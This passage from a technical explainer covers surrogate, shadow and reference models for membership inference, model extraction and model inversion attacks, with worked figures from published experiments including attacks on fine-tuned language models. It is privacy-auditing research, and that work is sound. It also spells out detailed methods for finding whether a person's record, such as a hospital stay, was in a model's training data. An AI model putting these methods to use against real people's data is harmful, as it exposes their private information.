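This is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies the formula to whether two observers are right or wrong on each input, ignoring which wrong label they choose, and calls the result error consistency. The expected agreement in the example is then 82%, because every case where both are wrong counts as agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two independent observers with 95% accuracy would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to use output probabilities as well.

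The correction makes a large difference to Jagielski and colleagues' own results. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.75% accuracy, either by training only on its answers or by also using unlabelled images, for which the copy's own guesses served as labels. The last column applies the formula to label agreement, assuming that wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes:

| Training data | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Corrected agreement |
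|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 250 | 53.4% | 53.6% | 0.05 |
| Answers only | 4,000 | 86.5% | 87.4% | 0.26 |
| Answers and unlabelled images | 250 | 88.0% | 88.8% | 0.29 |
| Answers and unlabelled images | 4,000 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 0.44 |

In every row, fidelity is within one percentage point of accuracy. The best copy agrees with the target on 94% of images, which is less than halfway from the level expected by coincidence to perfect agreement.

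Even this baseline is too low, because some images are hard for any model, so separately trained models do not make independent errors. Suppose that every model labels 80% of images correctly and is right half the time on the other 20%. Each model is still 90% accurate, but two unrelated models now agree on 85.6% of images. If models that mislabel a hard image always choose the same wrong label, they agree on 90%.

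A better baseline is a model of similar accuracy that never learned from the target, and Jagielski and colleagues included one in their largest experiment. Their target had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and they copied it by training on all of ImageNet, labelled with the target's answers. The best copy's fidelity was 96.2% on a measure that considers the five most probable labels. The same network trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels, without any queries, reached 95.1%, so the 1.3 million queries added about one percentage point.

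*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that corrected agreement (error consistency) cannot be high when two models differ much in accuracy. For models with accuracies of 95% and 75%, it can be at most 0.27, even if the better model errs only where the worse one does. A low score may therefore mean only that the surrogate is less accurate than the target.

### Randomness in training

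A builder who knows everything about how the target was made may still be unable to train an exact copy. Training starts with random weights and goes through the data in random order, and graphics processors can round sums slightly differently from run to run. Small differences early in training can grow into different answers on borderline inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, where test accuracy was about 90%. They trained copies on the target's answers, using the target's random choices for some copies and new ones for others:

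| Random choices shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Sharing the random choices hardly affected agreement on ordinary test images. Even with both fixed, so that only the processor's rounding varied, the copies disagreed with the target on 6.3% of images. Agreement was much lower on unusual inputs, where the training data does little to determine the answer. The ceiling of about 93% is specific to this dataset and training method, since the CIFAR-10 copy above reached 94.0%, but any learned copy has the same kind of limit.

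Fidelity rises slightly when the query pool contains more of the target's training images. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports copying an image classifier with three pools of CIFAR-10 images. Fidelity was 90.3% when none of the pool came from the target's training images, 91.3% when half of it did and 92.3% when all of it did.

A student network can also fail to match its teacher even when it is easily large enough to do so. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) finds such failures with modern architectures and investigates whether they occur because training does not find the matching weights. In its experiments, adding generated images to the distillation data for CIFAR-100 raised fidelity but lowered test accuracy. Accuracy and fidelity also moved in opposite directions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark of language models.

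For very small networks, Jagielski and colleagues avoided the limit by calculating the weights instead of learning them. Their networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces, and the change in slope where a hidden unit switches on depends on the weights into that unit. For handwritten-digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the calculated copies agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, they disagreed on two. The method took about 12 queries per parameter and needed raw outputs with 64-bit precision. It does not work if the target returns only labels, or on deeper networks.

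### Similar weights, similar mistakes?

Sharing the target's random initial weights does not make a copy more faithful on ordinary inputs, but sharing its pre-trained weights might. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained on the same data. Both networks in a pair started either from weights pre-trained on ImageNet or from random weights. The tasks included finding five diseases in chest X-rays and recognising objects in clip art.

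Pairs of models that started from ImageNet weights had much more similar features than pairs trained from scratch. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity on the X-rays ranged from 0.82 in an early block of layers to 0.16 in the last block. For pairs trained from scratch, it never exceeded 0.05. On clip art, the distance between the two models' weights was 178 for fine-tuned pairs and 822 for pairs trained from scratch.

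Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of each pair in varying proportions. A mixture of two fine-tuned networks performed about as well as either network alone, which suggests that both stayed in the same low-loss region around the pre-trained weights. A mixture of two networks trained from scratch performed much worse, even when both started from the same random weights. Sharing initial weights therefore keeps two models close only if those weights have already been trained.

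Whether such models also make the same mistakes is less clear. Neyshabur and colleagues report that fine-tuned pairs had fewer unshared mistakes, meaning inputs that only one of the two got wrong. That could simply be because they made fewer mistakes of any kind. Dividing by the number of inputs that at least one of the two got wrong allows for this to some extent:

| Task | Unshared mistakes, fine-tuned pair | Unshared mistakes, pair from scratch |
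|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, disease 1 | 24% | 30% |
| Chest X-rays, disease 2 | 43% | 49% |
| Chest X-rays, disease 3 | 6% | 9% |
| Chest X-rays, disease 4 | 29% | 35% |
| Chest X-rays, disease 5 | 51% | 53% |
| Clip art | 28% | 23% |

The X-ray results support the claim. The fine-tuned networks shared more of their mistakes than the networks trained from scratch on all five diseases, and the two kinds were within three points of each other in accuracy. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks were far more accurate (74% against 58%). They had fewer unshared mistakes (1,203 against 1,631), but these were a larger share of their total mistakes. The accuracies and error counts imply about 14,600 test images, which gives nearly the same error consistency for the fine-tuned pair (0.79) and the pair trained from scratch (0.77).

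Starting from the same pre-trained model makes two networks much more similar internally, but at most moderately more similar in their answers. Both networks in each pair were also trained on the same data. A surrogate builder usually has different data from the target's owner, so a surrogate and its target may well agree less than these pairs did.

### Matching what the surrogate is for

Someone who wants a working copy needs it to be accurate and doesn't benefit from repeating the target's mistakes. In the ImageNet experiment, a one-point gain in accuracy would matter much more to them than a one-point gain in fidelity.

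A surrogate for finding adversarial examples needs something else. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a model misclassify it, and an attacker without access to the target's weights can look for the change on a surrogate. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives how well this works. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss, which is the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest, and let ĝ be the surrogate's. A change of size ε along ĝ raises the target's loss by about

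ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, the attacker could raise it by ε‖g‖. If cos θ is 0.3, the surrogate achieves 30% of that. Two models can agree on every label in a test set and still have poorly aligned gradients. Transfer also depends on the size of g, which no surrogate can change, and on how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is trained on a different sample.

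Membership inference needs the scores themselves to match. Suppose that on the log(p / (1 − p)) scale that LiRA uses, the target gives non-members an average score of 3 and members an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An auditor who wants to flag one non-member in a thousand should set the threshold at 6.09. But the auditor has to find the threshold on a shadow model:

| Shadow model's average for non-members | Threshold | Non-members flagged on the target | Members flagged on the target |
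|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.59 | 0.48% | 5.6% |
| 3.0 | 6.09 | 0.10% | 1.8% |
| 3.5 | 6.59 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

If a shadow model scores non-members half a point too low, the auditor will mistake almost five times as many non-members for members as intended. Label agreement would not reveal this error, because scores of 2.5 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 92% and 95% on the correct class, and both give the same label.

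Xiao and colleagues make this requirement explicit. For each class, they compare the average output a shadow model gives its own training records with the average output the target gives its training records. An outsider cannot compute the target's half of this comparison, so they prove that, for models with the same structure and settings, the difference grows with the gap in training loss. They then assume that a valuable target has a very low training loss, which leaves a quality score that depends only on the shadow model:

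Q = −log₁₀(training loss) × (number of training records)^0.05.

In their experiments, the attack became more accurate as Q rose. Once Q reached 6, an attack using shadow models trained on 2,000 records was almost as accurate as one trained on the target's own data. With 2,000 records, a Q of 6 means a training loss of about 0.00008, or a typical probability of 99.99% on the correct class, so the shadow model has almost memorised its records. Training to such a low loss is appropriate only if the target has memorised its records too. If the target fits its training data loosely, the same shadow model would exaggerate the difference between members and non-members.

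### Shadow models with the wrong recipe

An outsider rarely knows exactly how the owner trained the target. Carlini and colleagues tested how much wrong guesses weakened LiRA on CIFAR-10, with targets and shadow models trained from scratch. The attack was strongest when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but a similar one did nearly as well. Against a public ResNet-34, for example, the attack found 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and using smaller or larger ResNets as shadow models reduced this to 4%. The choice of optimiser made almost no difference.

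Data augmentation mattered most. Owners often train on altered versions of each image, such as mirrored or shifted copies, and the attack weakened when Carlini and colleagues guessed the alterations wrongly. The attack uses the guessed alterations both to train its shadow models and to query the target, so part of this loss probably came from the queries. Querying 18 versions of an image instead of one raised the share of members found from 5.6% to 8.4%.

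The shadow models' data could come from entirely different records without weakening the attack, as long as it came from the same population. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models trained on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, the attack found fewer members at low false positive rates. But its performance averaged over all thresholds improved a lot, and Carlini and colleagues don't explain why.

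*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) reports a similar test of LiRA with four shadow models. The attack generally performed only slightly worse when the shadow models' architecture differed from the target's but belonged to the same family, though it could perform much worse when the two came from different families.

Mistakes in matching the surrogate to the target do more harm when the target is a fine-tuned model. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning used 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and changed only the last layer, or that layer and some small added components. The attacker knew the population the training data came from but not the learning rate or batch size.

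When these settings were chosen to make the shadow models as accurate as possible, the attack found on average only 25% as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1% as one that used the target's real settings. High accuracy on the task evidently did not guarantee that the shadow models would treat individual records as the target did.

Pradhan and colleagues' alternative is to choose the settings whose losses look most like the target's:

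1. Search for accurate settings on several shadow datasets, which gives a list of candidates.
2. Train one or more shadow models with each candidate.
3. Run each shadow model and the target on the shadow model's training data, and summarise each model's losses by a mean μ and a variance σ².
4. Choose the candidate with the smallest average divergence

½ [ (μ_S − μ_T)²/σ_S² + σ_T²/σ_S² − ln(σ_T²/σ_S²) − 1 ],

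where S stands for the shadow model and T for the target. The divergence is zero when the means and variances are equal.

Attacks with these settings found about as many members as attacks with the real ones, so keeping the settings secret gave the target no protection. Trying about 16 candidate settings, with one model each, was enough. With 20 trials per search and 128 shadow models, Pradhan and colleagues' formulas give 447 models to train. An attacker who knows the settings would train 128, and one who searches for the most accurate settings separately for each shadow model would train 2,560.

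The way training sets were drawn in these experiments may have helped the method. Each record had an even chance of being in any model's training set, so about half of the records in step 3 were members of the target's training set. An auditor whose data did not overlap with the target's would compare the shadow model's losses on members with the target's losses on non-members. Members usually have lower losses, so the comparison could favour settings that fit the shadow data too loosely. Using records that neither model trained on would avoid this, but would test only whether the models' losses match on non-members.

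Using the wrong architecture weakened the attack far more here than in Carlini and colleagues' tests. When the target was a ResNet and the shadow models were vision transformers, or the reverse, the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%. Matching the losses still found 75% more members than choosing for accuracy, though both counts were much smaller.

The two results are compatible, because Carlini and colleagues' milder cases swapped one model for another in the same family, while a ResNet and a transformer are very different. Fine-tuning may also have made the mismatch worse. When only the last layer is trained, the features a model extracts from an image depend entirely on its pre-trained weights, and an image with unusual features in one pre-trained network may have ordinary ones in another. Changing the architecture in this experiment also changed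 the pre-trained weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Still, the result gives anyone who plans to fine-tune a surrogate a good reason to find out which base model the target came from.

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, give another reason to imitate the target's training. They ran LiRA against the same architecture on the same dataset, once trained from scratch and once with only a new last layer trained on top of ImageNet-pretrained weights, and the attack performed differently in the two cases. The four attacks in their comparison that train shadow models all assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings, so published success rates for such attacks usually describe a well-matched surrogate.

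### How much of the surrogate to fine-tune

A builder who starts from pre-trained weights also has to decide which of them to change. The supplement to *From Head to Tail* compares two choices for model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct training examples from a model. The targets were face recognition models covering 8,631 people. The surrogates started from a public face model trained on other data and learned from the target's answers to generated faces. The table gives the share of the target's private photographs that each surrogate identified correctly, for a ResNet-50 target and faces generated in the style of a celebrity dataset:

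| Queries | Only the last layer fine-tuned | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.58% | 0.42% |
| 5,000 | 3.48% | 0.41% |
| 10,000 | 5.18% | 0.82% |

These figures are low, but guessing would score about 0.01%, and with 2,500 queries the target assigned no generated face to 88% of the people. Fine-tuning only the last layer was also better with another target and another style of face. Across all the comparisons, it was better by a factor of 2.4 to 8.5. This factor was smaller with 10,000 queries than with 2,500 in three of the four settings, which is consistent with extra data gradually repairing the damage.

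*From Head to Tail* attributes that damage to the surrogate losing its ability to extract features. This resembles the damage to inherited features in Boursier and Flammarion's small networks. The experiment measured accuracy, not fidelity, and did not include a lower learning rate for the early layers. Its result also does not carry over directly to membership inference. If the owner fine-tuned all of the target's weights, a shadow model in which only a new last layer was trained may memorise its records less than the target did, however good its features are.

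### Li and colleagues' routing experiment

Li and colleagues, who argued for fine-tuning the target on the grounds that similarity helps an attack, also tested which part of the target to fine-tune. Each target consisted of a routing network and a main network. The routing network, which they call the policy network, takes an image and produces a list of ones and zeros (336 in one design) that switches parts of the main network on or off. The main network then classifies the image using the parts that are on.

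Their attack model takes the main network's output scores and the routing list as input. They trained it by the usual shadow procedure, and the shadow models were copies of the target fine-tuned on substitute images. They compared three versions on the GaterNet design and averaged the results over four image datasets. They measured success as accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 0.5.

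| Part of the target fine-tuned | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Routing network only | 0.634 |
| Main network only | 0.804 |
| Both | 0.734 |

Li and colleagues suspect that the routing network is sensitive to fine-tuning. Each entry in the short list it produces controls part of the main network, so even slight fine-tuning can change its decisions a lot. The attack model is then trained on routing lists that the target would never produce. Freezing the routing network removes this mismatch, because the shadow model and the target then produce the same list for any image.

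This explanation is reasonable and fits the broader point that a surrogate must match the target in whatever information the attack uses. But Li and colleagues do not report how much the routing lists changed. A shadow model with a frozen main network may also have learned too little about its new members for the attack model to learn a clear difference between members and non-members.

Freezing the routing network during fine-tuning also means that its list for an image cannot depend on whether the image was in the shadow model's fine-tuning data. The list can still help the attack model by indicating what kind of image it is and how confident the main network should be. But any direct sign of membership in the list concerns the target's training data, not the shadow model's.

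The 0.804 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which also come from fine-tuning only the main network. Those results average about 0.64 for GaterNet on the same four datasets, and only one of the eight exceeds 0.8. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The order of the three versions may be right, but the size of the gaps between them is uncertain.

On GaterNet, the attack with fine-tuned shadow models averaged 0.642, and the baseline attack, which trained its shadow models from scratch, averaged 0.585. The baseline did slightly better in one of eight cases. Because the baseline also lacked the routing lists, isolating the effect of fine-tuning would take two more attacks, one with fine-tuned shadow models and only output scores, and one with shadow models trained from scratch and routing lists.

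The shadow models' accuracy raises a more serious doubt. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet as the main network, the target scored 85.17%, the shadow model trained from scratch scored 84.75% and the fine-tuned shadow model scored 95.99%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the new data in the substitute set. New data could explain some improvement, but at most doubling the number of images seems unlikely to remove almost three-quarters of the errors.

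A more likely explanation is that the target had trained on many of the images used to test the shadow model. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and the target and the shadow model each trained on 30,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these two training sets overlapped. But if the overlap was small, most of the images left to test the shadow model must have come from the target's training set. Suppose the fine-tuned shadow model got all of those images right and 85% of the others. Then about 73% of its test images would have to come from the target's training set to produce a score of 95.99%. The jump was much smaller on some other datasets, at less than a point over the target.

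Those test images were also the attack model's examples of non-members. If the target had trained on most of them, and the shadow model retained some information about them, the attack model was trained on mislabelled examples. This would tend to understate how well a fine-tuned shadow model works, though the frozen routing network makes the direction of the error hard to predict.

The printed algorithm also conflicts with the text. Its fine-tuning step uses the target's training and test data, but the text describes an attacker who fine-tunes on substitute data. This is probably a misprint, because an attacker would not have the target's training data and the next steps label the substitute images as the shadow model's members. If the code followed the printed algorithm, those "members" would include images that the shadow model had never trained on. The high test accuracies are consistent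 with either version.

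## Why must a surrogate also be independent of its target?

A reference model should estimate how the target would have scored a record if it had not been trained on that record. A surrogate fine-tuned from the target cannot fully do this, because its starting weights already reflect the target's training records. If the record under test is one of them, the surrogate scores it too high, and subtracting that score from the target's removes part of the evidence of membership.

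In the hospital example, the classifier put 97% probability on the right procedure. Suppose it would have put 90% on it if trained without this patient. On the log(p / (1 − p)) scale, these are scores of 3.48 and 2.20, so membership raised the score by 1.28. An ideal reference model would give 2.20, and subtracting its score from the classifier's would show the whole rise. A surrogate that kept 90% of the rise would put 96.6% on the procedure. The difference would then be only 0.13, and the auditor would take the record for a routine one.

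Researchers call this rise counterfactual memorisation. Savine's thesis on memorisation in fine-tuned language models, *AI Safety* (2024), defines it as a model's average performance on a record after training with that record, minus its average performance after training without it.

### An illustration

A simple model shows how similarity and independence pull against each other. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. It has four quantities:

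- m is the rise in the target's score that membership causes.
- k is the share of that rise that the surrogate keeps.
- s is the standard deviation of the noise in each model's score, which comes from the randomness of training and from the other training records.
- c is the correlation between the target's noise and the surrogate's.

For a non-member, the difference between the two scores is zero on average. For a member it is (1 − k)m. In both cases its standard deviation is s√(2(1 − c)), so the distance between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, is

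separation = (1 − k)m / (s√(2(1 − c))).

The table below compares three kinds of reference model when m = s = 1. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed, and guessing would find 0.1%.

| Reference model | k | c | Separation | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the target | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.9% |
| Common ancestor that never saw the private data | 0 | 0.8 | 1.58 | 6.6% |
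| Fine-tuned from the target | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.3% |

The common ancestor does best because it shares much of the target's noise, which subtraction cancels. For example, if both models underrate a certain kind of record, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared error. The surrogate fine-tuned from the target cancels even more noise, but it also cancels nine-tenths of the rise because it inherits the effects of the private training. Similarity to the target therefore helps only when it comes from before that training.

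Using more surrogates does not make up for a lack of shared ancestry here. Averaging n independent reference models gives a separation of m / (s√(1 + 1/n)), which is 0.89 with four models and never exceeds 1.

The surrogate in the last row may even be worse than no reference model. If records also differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2, an auditor who used only the target's score would have a separation of 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.32 with the surrogate.

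A surrogate fine-tuned from the target can still be the better choice. If c stays at 0.95, it beats an independent surrogate once k falls below 0.78, and beats the common ancestor once k falls below 0.5. Whether k falls that far depends on how quickly further training removes the rise, and further training will also lower c.

### When the surrogate only supplies examples

Shokri and colleagues instead use shadow models only to supply labelled examples for an attack classifier. A trace of the tested record in a shadow model does no direct harm here, because the attack never uses that model's score for the record.

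A shadow model's supposed non-members may have been in the target's training data, which can make an audit misleading. In the earlier example of a target with average scores of 3 for non-members and 4 for members, the right threshold was 6.09, which found 1.8% of members. If the auditor fine-tunes a shadow model from this target, and half of its "non-members" were in the target's training data and have kept 90% of the resulting rise in score, the auditor will set the threshold at 6.79. That threshold finds only 0.26% of members, so the audit would make the target look much safer than it is. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned shadow models may well have had this problem.

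An auditor can avoid it by using non-members that the target cannot have trained on, such as records created after its training ended. But these may also differ from the members in other ways, and an attack classifier could learn to tell old records from new ones. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) checks for such differences with a classifier that uses only the words of each text and never queries the target. This classifier did little better than guessing on the paper's data, so vocabulary alone did little to distinguish members from non-members.

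### How quickly models forget

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues trained models in pairs to measure how long a model retains traces of a training record. Only one model in each pair trained on a set of extra records. Both then continued training on the same ordinary data, while the researchers repeatedly tested whether they could still use an attack to identify the model that had seen the extra records.

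For image classifiers, they used membership inference. For speech and language models, they planted made-up secrets and measured exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possible secrets minus log₂ of the planted secret's rank in the model's ordering. A one-point fall in exposure means the secret is twice as hard to guess.

| Model | Extra records | What happened after they stopped appearing |
|---|---|---|
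| Image classifier (ImageNet) | One batch, repeated 10 times | The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% |
| Speech recogniser | Secrets repeated 20 times | Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps, and to about 2 after 40,000 more |
| Language model with 110 million parameters | Random strings, repeated 1 to 100 times | Exposure fell from about 2 to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps |

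Repetition kept images detectable for much longer. Images that the classifier had trained on only once were harder to detect after 200 steps than images it had trained on 10 times were after 20,000. Detectability also fell more slowly for hard examples than for easy ones, and model size made little difference.

If exposure is treated as a score, with guessing at 1, the speech recogniser kept roughly 35% of the rise above that level after 10,000 steps and 8% after 50,000. Both figures are below the break-even points in the illustration. The conversion is crude, because exposure measures a rank, not a probability, and c is unlikely to stay at 0.95 through so much training.

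The number of steps is a bigger obstacle for an auditor. With 1,000 fresh records in batches of 32, one pass takes about 31 steps, so 20,000 steps would mean about 640 passes over the same records. People fine-tune surrogates because they have little data, but forgetting on this scale takes a lot. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work that found continued training too slow a way to make models forget. That work used only small datasets, as they note, and an auditor's substitute dataset is usually small too.

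A low learning rate slows forgetting even more. When the image classifier's learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value, the model forgot records seen just before the drop much more slowly than those seen just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite the earlier records. Builders often fine-tune at a low learning rate to protect inherited features, as Boursier and Flammarion's small networks required, but this also preserves traces of the target's members.

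When the target saw a record also matters. Lu and colleagues divided a training set into ten parts and presented them in a fixed order. At a constant learning rate, the last parts were much easier to detect than the first. When the learning rate fell towards zero at the end of training, detectability peaked at an earlier part and then dropped, because the last updates were too small to leave much trace. An outside auditor does not know the order, so even a good estimate of the average k would not give the value of k for a particular patient.

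Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound on forgetting for a much simpler task, estimating the average of normally distributed data by gradient descent. Two models start from the same point, take one step on opposite records, and then continue on random data. After t further steps, a standard measure of how well anyone could tell the two models apart is at most proportional to 1/t. The bound is larger when the records are unusual, which agrees with the slow forgetting of hard examples.

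In these experiments, forgetting means that random later updates have hidden a trace without erasing it. An attacker who knew the whole training set and the exact order of the batches could replay the training, and the attack was still 97% accurate after 95 passes over the data. For clustering, Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case in which a single outlier changes the result no matter how much data follows.

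A trace can also be too faint to detect in the surrogate alone and still weaken the comparison. With k = 0.3 and m = s = 1, the surrogate's own score separates members from non-members by only 0.3 standard deviations. If c is 0.95, the difference between the two models' scores separates them by 2.21 standard deviations, compared with 3.16 without the trace. A membership test on the surrogate alone therefore can't show that it is safe to use as a reference.

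### Traces that pass through answers

A surrogate can acquire traces of the target's members without having the target's weights. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained student models only on a teacher's predictions, then attacked the students to find the teacher's members. For CIFAR-10, they trained the teacher on up to 30,000 images and the students on 14,725 others, after removing near-duplicates. They ran LiRA with shadow models trained in the same two stages, first teacher and then student.

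On average, the students leaked less than their teachers. A student cannot leak more, since all its information about the teacher's records comes through the teacher. But many records gained almost no protection. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on shopping records and less than 4 on Texas hospital stays.

For example, training on a picture of a red parrot made the teacher slightly more likely to predict "bird" for other pictures with similar red hues. Using the predictions on just ten other images, only two of which showed birds, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot picture was in the teacher's training set.

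Most predictions contained no such information. The attack on predictions did no better than guessing until the researchers looked at the score for the member's own class and kept only the ten most informative images for each record. Attacking a trained student worked better than attacking the predictions directly, even though the student had learned only from those predictions. The researchers suggest that training interpolates between the predictions, which makes the scattered information easier to extract.

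An auditor's reference model that is distilled from the target, like the one in Ye and colleagues' attack, may therefore have a k above zero even if it started from random weights. The records that were easiest to detect in the teacher also tended to be easiest to detect in the student, so such a reference would weaken the evidence most for the people whose privacy is most at risk. Training a surrogate to imitate the target on other records has the same drawback, because it raises c but can also raise k.

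*Students Parrot Their Teachers* reports the accuracy of attacks and does not measure k. Accuracy depends on the noise as well as on the rise, so a record might lose much of its rise and still be easy to detect if the noise around it also shrank. The paper also never uses a student as a reference model.

The leak depends on what the student learns from. It grew when the researchers put near-duplicates of the teacher's images back into the student's data, and shrank when they sharpened the teacher's predictions to bring them closer to plain labels. Going from the flattest setting to the sharpest one reduced the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% to about a quarter. So a surrogate trained on labels or generated text should inherit less than one trained on full probabilities.

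Jagielski and colleagues point out that, in model extraction, the same leak lets an attacker use the copy to test whether particular records were in the target's training data, without ever sending those records to the target. An owner who watches for suspicious queries about particular people would not see the test.

### Choosing a reference for a fine-tuned language model

For a fine-tuned language model, the obvious common ancestor is its base model. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared the base model with several alternatives as the reference model. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions in a text where the target's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each of these positions, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the correct token from the target's.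 The score is the sum of the positive differences divided by the absolute sum of the negative ones. Training on a text raises the probability of its tokens, so texts in the training set tend to have higher scores.

The target was GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), fine-tuned on news articles. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is no better than guessing). The last column converts the AUC to the separation between members and non-members that would produce it if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

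| Reference model | AUC | Equivalent separation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.895 | 1.77 |
| Base model fine-tuned on text the target generated | 0.891 | 1.74 |
| Base model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles | 0.864 | 1.55 |
| DistilGPT-2, a smaller model | 0.789 | 1.14 |
| Random weights | 0.591 | 0.33 |
| The target itself | 0.500 | 0 |

Most of this agrees with the illustration. The target is useless as its own reference because k is 1. A reference cancels less noise the further it moves from the base model, whether through different training data or a different architecture. Independence alone is therefore not enough. A network with random weights is completely independent of the target, but it is almost useless as a reference because it has learned no English and cannot estimate how difficult a text is.

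The reference trained on the target's generated text fits less well. It learned from the target after the private training, so k should be above zero and the attack should weaken, but its AUC fell by only 0.004. If c did not change, this corresponds to a k of about 2%.

The loss may be small because of how the researchers made the text. They gave the target the first 16 tokens of articles from another news dataset and let it continue for 112 more. The target was unlikely to repeat its own training articles after such openings, and each continuation shows only the sampled tokens, not the full probabilities that the students in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* were trained on. It is also possible that k was larger and a higher c made up for it. Ilić and colleagues do not report this comparison at low false positive rates, where a loss on a few heavily memorised texts would matter most.

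References of this kind come from an earlier attack, SPV-MIA. It also compares each text with slightly altered versions of itself, which takes about 42 passes through the models per text. Ilić and colleagues ran its published code on nine combinations of model and dataset, alongside EZ-MIA and a plain difference in loss between the target and its base model. The averages of their results are:

| Attack | Reference model | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
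|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | Base model | 0.78 | 5% |
| SPV-MIA | Trained on the target's generated text | 0.84 | 14% |
| EZ-MIA | Base model | 0.90 | 37% |

The formula would favor the base model over a reference trained on the target's text, such as SPV-MIA's. SPV-MIA still beat the plain difference in loss on six of nine AUC comparisons, but the attacks also compute different scores, so this does not show that SPV-MIA's reference was better. The results of the two attacks that share a reference model differ more from each other than from SPV-MIA's, which suggests that how an attack uses its reference matters at least as much as which reference it uses.

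A good reference also cannot reveal a rise that hardly exists. At a 1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA detected 82.6% of members when the smallest GPT-2 model was fully fine-tuned on the news articles, but 1.5% when it was fine-tuned with LoRA.

The illustration also fails at low false positive rates, because a single figure for separation does not capture unusually high scores among non-members. For a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on news summaries, an attack using the plain difference in loss had an AUC of 0.844. If the scores were normally distributed, it would have found about 18% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but it found 3.8%. A few non-members must have had very large differences, which raised the threshold. Ilić and colleagues examined EZ-MIA's errors in a separate test and found that the non-members it mistook for members were mostly short texts on which the base model did unusually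 badly.

### References fine-tuned on similar data

Another weakness of a base model is that it has not learned the subject of the private data. Fine-tuning a model on discharge records makes it better at predicting all discharge records, including those it never saw. Ilić and colleagues split the change in a token's log-probability into a memorisation effect, which only members have, and a generalisation effect, which comes from training on other texts. A base model has neither, so subtracting its log-probability from the target's leaves the generalisation effect in the difference. Because this effect varies from text to text, it adds noise.

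Fine-tuning the base model on fresh records from the same source should cancel much of that noise while leaving k at zero. Two groups of researchers have tested this, each on three models and three datasets. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DF-MIA*, used openly available data with a similar distribution to the target's, and Lu and colleagues used records held out from the target's own dataset. These are the averages over their nine comparisons:

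| Comparison | Base model, AUC | Fine-tuned on similar data, AUC | Base model, members found | Fine-tuned on similar data, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.784 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.889 | 14.2% | 21.6% |

The AUC rose in all 18 comparisons, and the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose in 15 of them. The exceptions were the three models that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned on medical conversations. For these, the share fell from 1.6–2.6% to 1.0–1.2%, about what guessing would give, even though the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.08. An auditor of medical data who looked only at the AUC would think the new reference had helped, although the attack could no longer identify any patient with confidence.

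Lu and colleagues also ran SPV-MIA, but they trained its reference model on the held-out records instead of generated text. The attack's average AUC of 0.871 is therefore not evidence about reference models that learn from the target.

A hospital can set aside records for fine-tuning such a reference, but an outsider may have no similar records. Fine-tuning the reference on a poor substitute can do harm, as it did with Wikipedia.

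### References fine-tuned on the records under test

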